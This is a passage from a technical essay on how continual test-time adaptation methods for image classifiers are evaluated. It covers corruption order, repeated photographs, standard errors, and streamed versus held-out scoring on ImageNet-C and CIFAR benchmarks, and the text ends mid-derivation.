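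A test could use CCC's calibrated blends in streams of 300 blocks of 5,000 images, the same length as the 20 ImageNet-C cycles of Hoang and colleagues. The repeated version would cycle through 15 blends 20 times, while the unrepeated version would use 300 different blends once each. All blends would be equally difficult for the source model, and both versions would have the same number of images, updates and changes of corruption. Each version would run once with the images shuffled and once with them grouped by label, for a total of four streams and 6 million images per method, fewer than in a single CCC run. Each photograph must appear equally often in all four streams, so that familiarity with particular images isn't mistaken for an effect of the corruptions.

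The following results are invented. They show the increase in error between the first 15 blocks and the last 15.

| | Unrepeated blends | Repeated blends |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 4 points | 4 points |
| Grouped labels | 30 points | 38 points |

Here the long stream alone would account for 4 points, and grouping the labels would add 26. Revisits would make no difference with shuffled labels and add 8 points with grouped labels. An investigator who ran only the label-correlated loop would see the total of 38 points and might attribute all of it to revisits.

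Three additions would make the results easier to interpret. Recording the error at several points along each stream would show how it depends on the number of updates. Running re-estimated statistics on the same streams would measure the immediate effect of grouped labels, which is unrelated to accumulation. Repeating the experiment with several random seeds would be essential because SAR's results varied so widely. Even with these additions, the unrepeated version would still contain partial revisits, because the 300 blends all use the same 15 basic corruptions.

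A simpler check slightly changes an ordinary loop. The experimenter leaves one corruption, such as pixelation, out of the first 19 cycles, replaces it with extra images of the others, and introduces it in the twentieth. If the model does as badly on this first encounter as it does on the twentieth in a normal loop, earlier visits to pixelation can't have caused the decline, and the model has deteriorated more generally. If it does clearly better, the earlier visits in the normal loop did specific harm.

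## Fixed and random corruption order

Hoang and colleagues repeat the same corruptions in the same order in each of their 20 cycles. A different order could change a method's score even with the same images and the same number of updates.

### Three ways to order a repeated run

The table shows three possible designs for a run with noise, blur and fog.

| Design | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
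| One fixed order for every cycle and run | noise, blur, fog | noise, blur, fog | noise, blur, fog |
| One random order per run (first run) | blur, fog, noise | blur, fog, noise | blur, fog, noise |
| One random order per run (second run) | fog, blur, noise | fog, blur, noise | fog, blur, noise |
| New random order in every cycle | noise, blur, fog | fog, noise, blur | blur, fog, noise |

With a fixed order, the same corruption always comes before blur, and blur always returns after the same number of images. A method that resets itself or slows its learning at set intervals could benefit if those intervals happen to match this timing. A designer can benefit more easily by trying several learning rates on this one sequence and publishing the rate that works best on it.

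Drawing one random order per run means that conclusions don't depend on a single order, provided there are several runs, but each corruption still returns at a fixed interval within a run. Drawing a new order for every cycle removes this regularity. With 15 corruptions, a fixed order always puts 14 other visits between two visits to the same corruption, while reshuffling puts between 0 and 28. The last corruption of one cycle is also the first of the next with probability 1/15, so a run of 20 cycles has on average 1.3 visits of double length.

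Maharana and colleagues describe another protocol, Continual Dynamic Change, in which corruptions recur irregularly and last for varying lengths of time. It is closer to real use, but a lower score under it could come from the corruptions' short durations as well as their irregular order.

### Reshuffling the order in every cycle

Hoang and colleagues compared their fixed order with a new random order in every cycle. They ran RoTTA and PeTTA for 20 cycles on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C with three random seeds, for a total of 60 random orders per dataset. They published the results only as error curves, without numerical values. As before, RoTTA's error rises past the source model's, while PeTTA's stays nearly level.

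RoTTA also collapsed on 60 other sequences, so one unlucky sequence probably did not cause this. The fixed order is therefore an adequate test for this kind of collapse, and other researchers can repeat it exactly.

The experiment provides much less evidence about rankings. With the fixed order on CIFAR-10-C, RoTTA and PeTTA are 47 points apart by the last cycle, so only a very large effect of order could reverse their ranking. PeTTA leads ROID by only 1.9 points on ImageNet-C, and the reshuffled test did not include ROID. Each reshuffled run also averages over 20 different orders, so orders that favour one method can offset orders that favour the other. The agreement between seeds therefore doesn't show how much scores would vary if each run repeated a different fixed order, which is the variation that matters for results from a single fixed loop.

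### Variation between orders in a single pass

Press and colleagues measured how corruption order affects results in one pass through ImageNet-C. They joined the 15 corruptions, each with 50,000 images at severity 5, in ten orders. SLR, one of the methods, uses a loss similar to entropy and a second loss that encourages the model to predict all classes equally often.

| Method | Accuracy over ten orders |
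|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0 ± 0.0% |
| Re-estimated statistics | 31.5 ± 0.02% |
| SLR | 12.4 ± 7.7% |
| Tent | 15.6 ± 3.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0 ± 0.68% |
| EATA | 41.8 ± 0.98% |
| ETA | 43.8 ± 0.33% |
| RDumb | 46.5 ± 0.15% |

Press and colleagues don't define the ±, but it is most likely the standard deviation, a measure of how far single runs typically lie from the mean. In another of their results, SLR's accuracy over the nine runs of CCC-Easy is 22.2 ± 18.4%. If 18.4 were the standard error of the mean, the standard deviation would be three times as large, about 55 points, but nine accuracies between 0 and 100% with a mean of 22.2% can't have a standard deviation above 44. The ± values need some caution, because identical ones appear beside different accuracies on a second benchmark with 12 other corruptions. One of the two sets is almost certainly a copying mistake.

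Results vary most across corruption orders for methods that fail during the pass, and much of this variation can come from which corruptions precede the failure. In *Robust Mean Teacher for Continual and Gradual Test-Time Adaptation*, Döbler, Marsden and Yang (2022) give the accuracy of re-estimated statistics on each corruption in ImageNet-C. It is 65.1% on brightness, 48.7% on pixelation and 47.9% on fog, but only 15 to 16% on each kind of noise. If a method matched these figures on the first three corruptions and then fell to zero, its average over all 15 would be 10.8% when the stream opened with brightness, pixelation and fog, but 3.1% when it opened with the three noises, even though it failed at the same point in both cases.

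Whether a method counts as collapsed can also depend on the corruption order. Tent's mean accuracy over ten orders is 2.4 points below the source model's, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so Tent probably stayed above the source model in some of them.

*Supplementary Materials for Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios* lists the error on every corruption for ten corruption orders on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. Each run is a single pass at severity 5 over a label-correlated stream. The means and standard deviations below are calculated from the published average for each order.

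| Method | CIFAR-10-C error, mean and standard deviation | CIFAR-100-C error, mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Re-estimated statistics | 75.2%, 0.05 | 52.9%, 0.04 |
| Tent | 85.3%, 0.8 | 93.2%, 0.9 |
| CoTTA | 83.1%, 0.7 | 52.8%, 0.6 |
| NOTE | 30.5%, 0.6 | 76.1%, 1.4 |
| RoTTA | 26.3%, 0.7 | 35.9%, 0.4 |

RoTTA has the lowest error in all 20 comparisons, so its first place doesn't depend on the order. On CIFAR-100-C, CoTTA has lower error than re-estimated statistics in six orders and higher error in four, so a researcher who tried only one order could have reported either ranking.

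Some papers report an average over orders without any measure of spread. *Decorate the Newcomers* (Gan, Bai and colleagues, 2022) reports errors averaged over ten ImageNet-C sequences, including 66.5% for Tent and 63.0% for CoTTA. In the single standard order, Döbler and colleagues report nearly equal errors of 62.6% for Tent and 62.7% for CoTTA. The two experiments must differ in ways other than order, because the error with re-estimated statistics, which order can hardly affect, is also 3.5 points higher in Gan and colleagues' table (72.1% against 68.6%). Tent's extra 3.9 points therefore can't be attributed to order.

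### Similar corruptions next to each other

Adapting to one corruption can help a model with a similar one that follows. Shot noise comes fourth in three of the ten orders in the RoTTA supplement, so the model has made about the same number of updates before reaching it in all three.

| Corruption just before shot noise | RoTTA's error on shot noise, CIFAR-10-C | RoTTA's error on shot noise, CIFAR-100-C |
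|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 31.9% | 40.5% |
| Fog | 33.6% | 42.1% |
| Zoom blur | 33.8% | 43.9% |

Error is lowest after Gaussian noise on both datasets. Re-estimating the statistics gives nearly the same error in all three positions, so the images were no easier in that position. The advantage is modest, at 1.6 to 3.4 points, and each figure comes from one run.

A corruption may be harder to adapt to when it follows a dissimilar one. On CIFAR-10-C, RoTTA misclassifies 31.4% of the low-contrast images when they follow Gaussian and shot noise, but 16.5% when they follow defocus blur. RoTTA's normalization statistics keep about half of their earlier values after 14 updates. Each corruption has about 157 batches, so the earlier statistics could raise the error only on the early batches, and changes to the model's weights would have to explain the rest of the difference. On CIFAR-100-C,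 the same two orders give error rates of 33.9% and 33.6%, so the effect isn't general.

### Hard corruptions first

The standard order used by Wang, Fink and colleagues starts with Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. These are the three hardest ImageNet-C corruptions for the source model, which misclassifies 97 to 98% of the images that have them. A method that learns from its own predictions therefore starts with labels that are nearly all wrong.

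To test this, Döbler and colleagues sorted the corruptions by the source model's error. Their comparison includes AdaContrast, which learns partly by matching altered views of an image, and GTTA-MIX, which trains on blended images to narrow the gap between clean and corrupted ones. It also includes two plain teacher–student methods that differ only in their loss. The table gives errors on ImageNet-C.

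| Method | Standard order | Hardest first | Easiest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-estimated statistics | 68.6% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| Tent | 62.6% | 62.8% | 60.2% |
| AdaContrast | 65.5% | 66.3% | 60.2% |
| GTTA-MIX | 57.1% | 60.2% | 58.8% |
| Teacher, ordinary cross-entropy | 65.9% | 66.4% | 61.2% |
| Teacher, symmetric cross-entropy | 62.8% | 63.5% | 51.5% |
| RMT with access to source images | 57.9% | 57.5% | 50.3% |

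The order of the corruptions can change which method ranks higher. GTTA-MIX beats the teacher with symmetric cross-entropy by 3.3 points when the hardest corruptions come first, but loses to it by 7.3 points when the easiest come first. The ranking also reverses on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, with smaller margins.

In the standard order, every method except GTTA-MIX scores within a point of its hardest-first result. The usual ImageNet-C ranking is therefore close to the ranking for streams that start with the hardest conditions. A camera installed on a clear day would record the easiest conditions first.

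Tent's CIFAR-10-C results contradict Döbler and colleagues' conclusion that all methods do better when corruptions are ordered from easiest to hardest. In their table, Tent's error is 19.6% with the hardest corruptions first and 20.2% with the easiest first. On CIFAR-100-C, where Tent collapses, starting with easy corruptions lowers its error from 66.9% to 52.1%. The earlier arithmetic partly accounts for this drop, since a late collapse adds less error when only hard corruptions remain.

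The spread between repeated runs in one order doesn't measure these effects. For RMT with source images, Döbler and colleagues report 57.9 ± 0.26% from five runs in the standard order, but putting the easiest corruptions first changes the result by more than seven points.

### Gradual and abrupt changes

In the standard stream, each corruption is at severity 5 from its first image. The usual gradual version raises each corruption from severity 1 to 5 and lowers it back to 1 before switching to the next. The table compares errors only on the severity-5 images, so both versions are scored on equally strong corruption.

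| Method | CIFAR-10-C, abrupt | CIFAR-10-C, gradual | ImageNet-C, abrupt | ImageNet-C, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-estimated statistics | 20.4% | 20.4% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| Tent | 20.7% | 25.1% | 62.6% | 58.9% |
| AdaContrast | 18.5% | 15.8% | 65.5% | 72.6% |
| CoTTA | 16.2% | 14.2% | 62.7% | 43.1% |
| RMT without source images | 14.5% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 41.5% |

On ImageNet-C, Tent and CoTTA tie in the abrupt stream, but CoTTA leads by almost 16 points in the gradual one. Döbler and colleagues attribute such gains to slow teachers, which work better when a problem gets harder step by step. Their experiment can't confirm this explanation, because the gradual stream also has nine stages per corruption instead of one. By the time the model reaches severity 5, it has already adapted to four milder stages of the same corruption, and it makes about nine times as many updates over the whole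 stream. A fairer control would keep the nine stages and shuffle their severities.

Gradual change makes Tent worse on CIFAR-10-C, probably because the sequence is longer. Tent's error at severity 5 also rises on CIFAR-100-C, from 60.9% to 75.9%, even though the changes are gentler. This fits the view that its errors accumulate with updates.

Gan and colleagues also averaged results on the gradual CIFAR-10-C stream over ten sequences. Over all severities, Tent's error was 30.7%, compared with 20.4% in Döbler and colleagues' experiment. Re-estimating the statistics gave an error of 13.7% in both, so the streams appear equally difficult, unlike on ImageNet-C. Order is therefore a plausible reason for Tent's ten extra points, though different batch sizes or learning rates could also have contributed.

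The type of corruption can change gradually, as well as its severity. CCC fades one corruption into another. Maharana and colleagues describe a different benchmark, Continual Gradual Shifts, in which images with the new corruption gradually replace those with the old one. Batches near a transition then contain both corruptions, which creates a problem for batch statistics that a slow change in severity doesn't.

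### Whether methods exploit a predictable order

Maharana and colleagues write that because the standard sequence is fixed, "methods implicitly exploit the predictable ordering". They give no experiment to support this claim, and it could mean two things.

The models themselves probably don't anticipate the next corruption. In a single pass each corruption occurs once, so there is no repeated pattern to learn. A loop does repeat the order, but losses such as entropy or agreement with a teacher train the model for current or stored images, not for the next corruption. The reshuffled cycles of Hoang and colleagues are a partial test. If PeTTA had relied on a regular sequence, its error should have risen when the sequence became random, but the curves show no apparent rise.

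Designers may still have fitted their settings to the sequence, and RoTTA is a possible example. The supplement reports tests of RoTTA's settings on CIFAR-100-C, in the order that Hoang and colleagues later adopted for their cycles, and the default value of every setting tested performed best. Among the ten orders, RoTTA's error is also lowest in this one on both datasets, at 25.2% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with an average of 26.4% in the other nine orders, and 35.0% on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 36.0%.

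NOTE also has its lowest CIFAR-100-C error in this order, so the difference may come from an easy order rather than from tuning. On CIFAR-10-C, however, NOTE does slightly worse in this order than on average. Even if tuning explains the whole difference, the difference is only about one point, far less than RoTTA's lead over the next-best method. A direct test would be to tune several methods on one order and compare their scores on that order with their scores on new ones.

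### How many orders a comparison needs

Let Δ be the average difference between two methods, and let s be the standard deviation of that difference from one order to another. The approximate number of random orders needed is

n = 7.85 · (s/Δ)² + 2

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The added 2 corrects for estimating s from few orders.

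For Tent and SLR in the results of Press and colleagues, Δ is 15.6 − 12.4 = 3.2 points. Results for the individual orders would give s directly. Without them, one can treat the two spreads as independent, which gives s = √(3.5² + 7.7²) = 8.5. Then n = 7.85 · (8.5/3.2)² + 2, or about 57 orders, so the ten in the experiment are too few to establish which method is better. The table shows the formula applied to other pairs of methods.

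| Comparison | Δ (points) | s (points) | Orders needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoTTA and NOTE, CIFAR-10-C | 4.3 | 1.2 | 3 |
| ETA and EATA, ImageNet-C | 2.0 | 1.0 | 5 |
| Tent and SLR, ImageNet-C | 3.2 | 8.5 | 57 |
| CoTTA and re-estimated statistics, CIFAR-100-C | 0.09 | 0.62 | about 370 |

Ten orders are enough when two methods differ by at least s. The methods in the last pair in the table are best treated as tied.

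Both methods should run on the same corruption orders, and s should be calculated from the difference between them on each order. Pairing the results this way doesn't always make s smaller. In the CIFAR-10-C results, RoTTA tended to do well on orders where NOTE did badly, so s is 1.2 points, while treating the two spreads as independent would give 1.0.

All these values of s come from single passes. A comparison over 20 cycles needs its own estimate of s, from several runs that each repeat a different order, because an early advantage could fade or grow over the cycles.

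## Repeated corruptions and repeated images

Changing the order of the corruptions doesn't change the photographs. When an ordinary loop repeats fog, it also repeats the same foggy images, so a better score the second time could come from the model's earlier exposure to fog or to those particular images.

### How often each photograph appears

CIFAR-10-C applies all 15 corruptions to the same 10,000 photographs, so one cycle shows each photograph 15 times, and 20 cycles show it 300 times. Maharana and colleagues give the length of a looped stream as R·K·n, for R rounds of K corruptions with n images each. Adding rounds lengthens the stream, but the number of different photographs stays at n.

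Even a single pass through the corruptions repeats photographs, because by the time the last corruption arrives, the model has already processed each one in 14 other versions. *Shared & Domain Self-Adaptive Experts with Frequency-Aware Discrimination for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes the standard protocol as one in which the model sees each sample only once, which is true only if each corrupted version of a photograph counts as a separate sample.

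Definitions of recurrence usually mention only the corruption. *SloMo-Fast* (2025) defines a cyclic stream by the group of corruptions that returns, with each image drawn from that group's distribution. Taken literally, this definition means a returning corruption would bring new images, but a benchmark with a fixed set of files soon runs out of new images.

This matters when researchers treat a repeated run as a test of memory for corruptions. *Class-aware Domain Knowledge Fusion and Fission for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) compares methods by their mean error over ten rounds of ImageNet-C and credits its own method's advantage largely to knowledge retained from earlier corruptions. If the photographs also return, some of that knowledge could be about the photographs. The ten-round mean also doesn't show whether a method improved when corruptions returned or was already better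 in the first round.

### Learning about photographs without labels

Suppose a model's accuracy on Gaussian noise rises from 75% in the first cycle to 80% in the tenth. The model may have become better at handling noise, or only at classifying these 10,000 photographs. A deployed camera rarely takes exactly the same picture twice, so only the first improvement would be useful.

One reply is that the model can't memorize the right answers because it never receives labels. This is correct for entropy minimization on a single picture, where repetition makes the model more certain of its answer but doesn't change the answer. In the earlier example, the model gave a picture probability 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog. Ten gradient steps on that picture alone, with learning rate 1, raise the probability of cat to 0.90, whether the picture shows a cat or a dog.

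A model that updates during testing may benefit from seeing the same photograph with different corruptions. The standard CIFAR-10 source model misclassifies most images with Gaussian noise but few with altered brightness, so its prediction on the brightness version can act as a label for the photograph. If the update links that prediction to details still visible under noise, the model may classify the noisy version correctly next time without having learned anything about noise in general. Repetition can also do harm, because the model may reinforce a mistake each time it sees a photograph it misclassifies.

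How much a model can memorize depends on which parameters it may change. In *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation*, Mummadi, Rambach and colleagues (2021) adapted a ResNet-50 to each ImageNet-C corruption separately, with five passes over the same images. The averages below are calculated from their results for the 15 corruptions at severity 5. SLR is their method.

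| Method | After one pass | After five passes |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Tent | 46.4% | 39.9% |
| SLR | 51.9% | 53.1% |
| Adaptation with the true labels | – | 65.0% |

Even with the true labels, the model misclassified 35% of the images it had adapted to, so it did not memorize the set in five passes with the few parameters it could change. SLR gained 33.9 points in the first pass and only 1.2 in the next four, while Tent lost 6.5. This is good evidence against large-scale memorization by methods that adjust only normalization parameters, but weaker evidence against it for CoTTA, which can change every weight.

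Mummadi and colleagues also adapted models to only some of the classes, or only some of the images in each class, and then measured accuracy on the whole set. A small part was enough for reasonable accuracy, and they concluded that the model had learned to compensate for the corruption instead of overfitting. The result does show that the benefit extends to unseen images, but the combined score doesn't separate them from the images used for adaptation, where the model may do better. If the model adapted to 10% of the images and did 20 points better on those than on the rest, the combined score would be only 2 points above the score on unseen images.

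### Revisits with the same images and with new ones

Researchers have run long tests that repeat the corruptions with either the same images or new ones. *Not Every Correction Helps* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed set of 5,000 images for each ImageNet-C corruption, or 75,000 per cycle, and repeated the cycle ten times. *IMSE* (Baek, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divided the 50,000 images of each corruption into ten sets of 5,000 and used a different set in each round. Both studies used a vision transformer, severity 5 and batches of 64.

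IMSE adjusts the strength of existing components in the network's layers. IMSE-Retrieval, its version for continual runs, stores the adjusted values when the incoming images change and reloads the best-matching set when similar images return. ViDA adds small trainable modules to the network. The table gives accuracy in three of the ten rounds.

| Method | New images, round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Same images, round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
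|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 49.2% | 49.8% | 50.0% | 44.2% | 44.2% | 44.2% |
| Tent | 53.3% | 57.5% | 58.1% | – | – | – |
| CoTTA | 49.7% | 53.2% | 54.0% | 45.2% | 46.6% | 45.3% |
| ViDA | 53.7% | 59.1% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 57.5% | 54.9% |
| IMSE-Retrieval | 63.7% | 64.8% | 65.3% | – | – | – |

With new images, the source model's score varies between 49.2% and 50.7% over the ten rounds because some sets are easier than others. Tent gained 4.8 points between the first and last rounds, but the source model gained 0.8 on the same images, so about 4.0 points came from adaptation. The same subtraction gives 3.5 points for CoTTA, 5.3 for ViDA and 0.8 for IMSE-Retrieval.

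No corrupted image appeared twice, so memorized images can't explain these gains. They could come from memory for corruptions or from the additional updates every method had made by the last round. IMSE-Retrieval was already 14.5 points above the source model in the first round, before any corruption had returned. Its results are strong evidence that it stays accurate over ten rounds, but only weak evidence that its stored values help when a corruption returns.

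Repeating the same images did not reliably inflate scores. Of the ten adaptation methods that Zhang and colleagues tested, six ended with higher accuracy than in the first round, by at most 3.4 points, and four ended with lower accuracy. PAID fell from 57.8% to 40.2%, and AEA reached 59.5% in the third round, then dropped to 8.0% in the fourth and 0.1% in the fifth.

CoTTA's accuracy was almost the same in the first and last rounds, but its calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) grew from 7.5 to 36.9 points. This resembles the cat-or-dog example, in which repetition changed the model's confidence but not its answer. Baek and colleagues did not report calibration, so we can't rule out that new images would have caused the same drift.

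CoTTA and ViDA both gained more with new images than with old ones, the opposite of what large-scale memorization would produce. But the two studies aren't a controlled comparison, because their source models' scores differ by about six points on average, and on the contrast corruption one scores 31.3% and the other 8.6%. Differences in how the studies prepared the images for the network could explain these gaps.

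An older experiment used pictures that are not altered versions of one another. Kerssies, Kılıçkaya and Vanschoren (2022), in *Evaluating Continual Test-Time Adaptation for Contextual and Semantic Domain Shifts*, adapted a model trained on real photographs to the paintings, clip art and sketches in DomainNet. After one pass, Tent and CoTTA were practically tied on sketches, at 53.2% and 53.3%. Kerssies et al. then repeated all of the roughly 73,000 pictures several times, shuffling them within each style before every pass. Tent's accuracy declined quickly, while CoTTA's kept improving and passed Tent's best.

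In DomainNet, a model can't use an easy version of a picture to label a harder version, so CoTTA's improvement must have another source. The experiment didn't include new pictures, so the improvement could still be partly specific to the ones it used. Kerssies and colleagues did not try lower learning rates for Tent in the long experiment, and they caution that CoTTA's performance might decline later.

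Some designs mix the two kinds of revisit. In each of three rounds, *Shared & Domain Self-Adaptive Experts* uses new parts of a dataset of artistic renditions and a dataset of sketches, but reuses all of ImageNet-A because it is small. Comparing the datasets wouldn't isolate the effect of reuse, since they also differ in content and difficulty.

### A two-by-two test

Separating the two effects requires testing old and new corruptions on both old and new images. Suppose a model adapts to Gaussian noise on 5,000 photographs, and the experimenter then freezes it so that it can't adapt further during testing. The new corruption is fog, and the new images are a second set of 5,000 photographs. The invented numbers below are gains over the source model's accuracy on the same images, which corrects for one set being easier than the other.

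| | Old images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| Old corruption | A = 24 points | B = 20 points |
| New corruption | C = 13 points | D = 12 points |

Three subtractions separate the effects:

Effect of the corruption = B − D = 8 points

Effect of the photographs = C − D = 1 point

Extra effect of the exact combination = A − B − C + D = 3 points

The 12 points in D come from general adaptation, which helps even with a new corruption and new photographs. These points and the three effects add up to the 24 points in A. In this example, the model has learned mainly about noise, and a little that applies only to these particular noisy pictures.

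Noise and fog leave different amounts of room for improvement, so the experimenter should average the results of four runs, one for each combination of old corruption and old set of photographs.

An ordinary loop gives results only for the left-hand column. After the opening corruption, the first visit to each corruption reuses old photographs (C), and later visits repeat the corruption as well (A). C and A differ by 11 points in the example, but only 8 of those points would remain with new photographs.

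New image sets don't completely solve this problem. Within each of their ten rounds, Baek and colleagues probably used a single set of 5,000 photographs for all 15 corruptions. If each corruption had had its own random set, the source model's average should have varied between rounds with a standard deviation of about 0.18 points, but the published averages have a standard deviation of 0.43 points. Shared photographs would explain the larger value, because an unusually easy set raises the score on every corruption. If so, only the first corruption in each round was applied to photographs that were entirely new to the model. Before the model was tested on fog in round 2, it had already processed the same photographs with nine other corruptions.

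One cycle of 15 corruptions, with 5,000 different photographs for each, would need 75,000 photographs, but ImageNet-C has only 50,000. Lim and colleagues also ran one long pass with all 50,000 photographs per corruption. That pass has as many images as ten cycles with 5,000 per corruption, and no corrupted image appears twice, but each photograph still appears 15 times. CCC's random crops vary the pictures but don't add new photographs. An experimenter could avoid reusing photographs by choosing smaller sets or applying the corruption algorithms to other labelled photographs.

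No published experiment appears to fill all four cells. Mummadi and colleagues nearly filled the top row, but they combined A and B in one score and restored the source model before each new corruption.

### Uncertainty with repeated photographs

Repeated photographs also make a score look more precise than it is. If a model has accuracy p on n independent images, the standard error, which measures how far the result would typically vary with a different sample of images, is

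SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 80% accuracy on 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points. The three million predictions of a 20-cycle run are not independent, because an unusual photograph tends to be difficult every time it appears. Treating them as independent would wrongly reduce the standard error to 0.02 points. In the extreme case of a frozen model that processes each image separately, the last 19 cycles repeat the first cycle's predictions and add no information.

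If each photograph appears m times, and ρ is the average correlation between the correctness of two predictions on the same photograph, the standard error becomes

SE = √( p(1 − p)/n · (1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m )

With 10,000 photographs and m = 300, the result is 0.02 points if ρ = 0 and 0.4 if ρ = 1. The variation between rounds in Baek and colleagues' source model implies a ρ of roughly one third between different corruptions, which would give 0.23 points. Predictions on the same photograph with the same corruption are probably more strongly correlated, so the true value for a 20-cycle run is likely between 0.23 and 0.4, and extra cycles hardly reduce it.

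Comparisons between methods can be more precise than the individual scores, because both methods face the same difficult photographs. Suppose method A is right on 81% of 10,000 images and method B on 80%. Treating the two results as independent gives the difference of 1 point a standard error of 0.56. If only A is right on 300 images and only B is right on 200, the paired standard error is

√(300 + 200 − (300 − 200)²/10,000) / 10,000 = 0.22 percentage points

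Images that both methods get right or both get wrong cancel out. The difference is now about 4.5 standard errors instead of 1.8, so the choice of photographs is very unlikely to explain it.

For a repeated run, the calculation should first average the difference between the methods over all 300 appearances of each photograph. The standard error is then the standard deviation of these 10,000 averages divided by √10,000. This calculation remains valid however the predictions for the same photograph are correlated, because each photograph contributes only one average.

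Pairing results by corruption doesn't make them independent. Guha Majumdar and Saha compared each method with the source model on 75 combinations of corruption and severity, using a test based on the ranks of the differences, and found p-values below 10⁻¹². But all 75 combinations use the same photographs, and the five severities of each corruption are related. If the 15 corruptions are treated as the independent units, the smallest p-value this test could give is 2/2¹⁵, or about 0.00006. Average gains of 12 to 13 points leave little doubt that adaptation helped on this benchmark, but the published p-values overstate the strength of the evidence.

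Even a correct paired calculation accounts only for the uncertainty from the choice of photographs. When a model adapts during testing, one bad update can affect its predictions on thousands of later images, so results on different photographs aren't fully independent either. Measuring the uncertainty this adds requires several complete runs with different random seeds and corruption orders.

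## Streamed and matched-split scores

In most of the experiments so far, the score counts predictions the model made while still adapting. An experimenter can instead pause the run, copy the model, and test the copy on photographs it has not adapted to. The same methods can rank differently under the two procedures, even on the same run.

### The two definitions

Suppose a stream has T batches and N images in total. Let θ(t) be the weights when batch t arrives. The streamed score is the accuracy of the predictions along the way:

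Streamed score = (1/N) Σₜ Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ; θ(t)) = yᵢ]

The inner sum runs over the images in batch t. f(x; θ) is the class that a model with weights θ predicts for image x, y is the correct class, and 1[…] equals 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. A different version of the model classifies each batch, so the score averages over T versions.

For the matched-split score, the experimenter sets aside a collection H of photographs before the run starts. At checkpoint t, a frozen copy of the model classifies all of them with corruption c at severity s:

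Matched-split score(t, c, s) = (1/|H|) Σⱼ 1[f(xⱼ(c,s); θ(t)) = yⱼ]

The sum runs over the photographs in H, |H| is their number, and xⱼ(c,s) is photograph j with corruption c applied at severity s. Every method and checkpoint is scored on the same images, so a difference between two scores can't come from one set being easier.

"Matched split" is a label used here for convenience, not an established term. Papers with this kind of design refer to held-out images, disjoint image sets, or adapting on target training data and testing on target test data.

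A streamed evaluation can also compare methods fairly. Guha Majumdar and Saha gave every method the same sequence of batches and started each one from a fresh copy of the source model. But the first and last batches of such a stream contain different images, so a change in accuracy along the stream partly reflects differences in how hard the images are to classify.

### An example over 50 batches

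Suppose method A learns slowly. Its accuracy is 50% in the first 10 batches of a new corruption and 80% in the next 40. Method B has an accuracy of 76% throughout. Their streamed scores are

A: (10 × 50% + 40 × 80%)/50 = 74%

B: 76%

If each method does as well on held-out photographs as on streamed ones, copies frozen at the end of the stream score 80% for A and 76% for B. B has the better streamed score and A has the better matched-split score, and both results are correct.

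The streamed score measures how many pictures a system will get right from the moment conditions change, provided it has time to make its updates. This is the relevant score for a car that drives into fog, because the first pictures in the fog matter as much as later ones. The matched-split score measures how accurate the model has become by the time it is tested. A factory would prefer A if it let a camera adapt for an hour before relying on it, or copied the adapted weights to other cameras with lenses that are dirty in the same way.

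### Block length

The streamed ranking can depend on how long each corruption lasts. After n batches (n ≥ 10), A's streamed score is 80 − 300/n percent, which equals B's streamed score at n = 75. The table applies this formula to common test lengths, with 64 images per batch.

| Length of the corruption | A, streamed | B, streamed | A, matched split at the end | B, matched split at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
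| 50 batches | 74.0% | 76.0% | 80% | 76% |
| 79 batches (5,000 images) | 76.2% | 76.0% | 80% | 76% |
| 157 batches (10,000 images) | 78.1% | 76.0% | 80% | 76% |
| 782 batches (50,000 images) | 79.6% | 76.0% | 80% | 76% |

Real methods can learn much more slowly than A. In the single-corruption experiments of Press and colleagues, ETA's accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 195 batches. Many ImageNet-C runs give a method only 5,000 images per corruption, 40% of that number. If such a run is episodic, it ends while ETA is still improving, so the score mainly reflects early adaptation. A continual run is harder to interpret because the model enters each corruption with weights already adapted to others.

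With all 50,000 images of a corruption, ETA would peak after 12,500 and then slowly decline. A single matched-split score at the end would measure ETA while it is still improving in the short test and after it has started to decline in the long one. Checkpoints after 2,500, 5,000, 12,500 and 50,000 images, for example, would show both the speed of learning and the later decline. The 12,500 figure comes from the four extra corruptions, so the best checkpoints could differ for another corruption, method or learning rate.

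Press and colleagues chose RDumb's reset interval to optimize a streamed score on the same four extra corruptions. They settled on 1,000 batches, about five times as long as ETA takes to reach its peak accuracy. Resetting at the peak would avoid the decline, but the model would spend all its time relearning. Since ETA loses accuracy more slowly than it gains it, a longer interval gives more correct predictions overall.

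Scoring on held-out photographs also makes trends easier to see. When Press and colleagues joined the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions into one stream, CoTTA's accuracy was clearly falling, but they could not tell whether it would settle above or below the source model's, because the stream was short and its difficulty changed with every corruption. In response, they calibrated the difficulty of their own benchmark, CCC. Testing frozen copies of the adapting model on one fixed set of images also removes the changes in difficulty from the accuracy curve, but a short stream may still end before accuracy settles.

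### Predicting before or after the update

The formula for the streamed score uses θ(t), the weights before the update on batch t. Other procedures use later weights.

| Procedure | Weights that classify batch t |
|---|---|
| Predict first, then update | θ(t) |
| Update first, then predict | θ(t+1) |
| Adapt to the whole test set, then predict | θ(T+1) |

To save computation, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues made Tent predict before updating, so that one pass through the network gives both the predictions and the entropy for the update. CoTTA also predicts first. Its teacher's averaged prediction is both the student's target and the prediction that is scored, and both networks change afterwards. In the recurring protocol of Hoang and colleagues, the update comes before the prediction.

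In a table of long runs, this difference should hardly matter. Let a(t) be the expected accuracy of the weights θ(t) on a typical batch. Updating first replaces the average of a(1) to a(T) with the average of a(2) to a(T+1), and nearly all the terms cancel:

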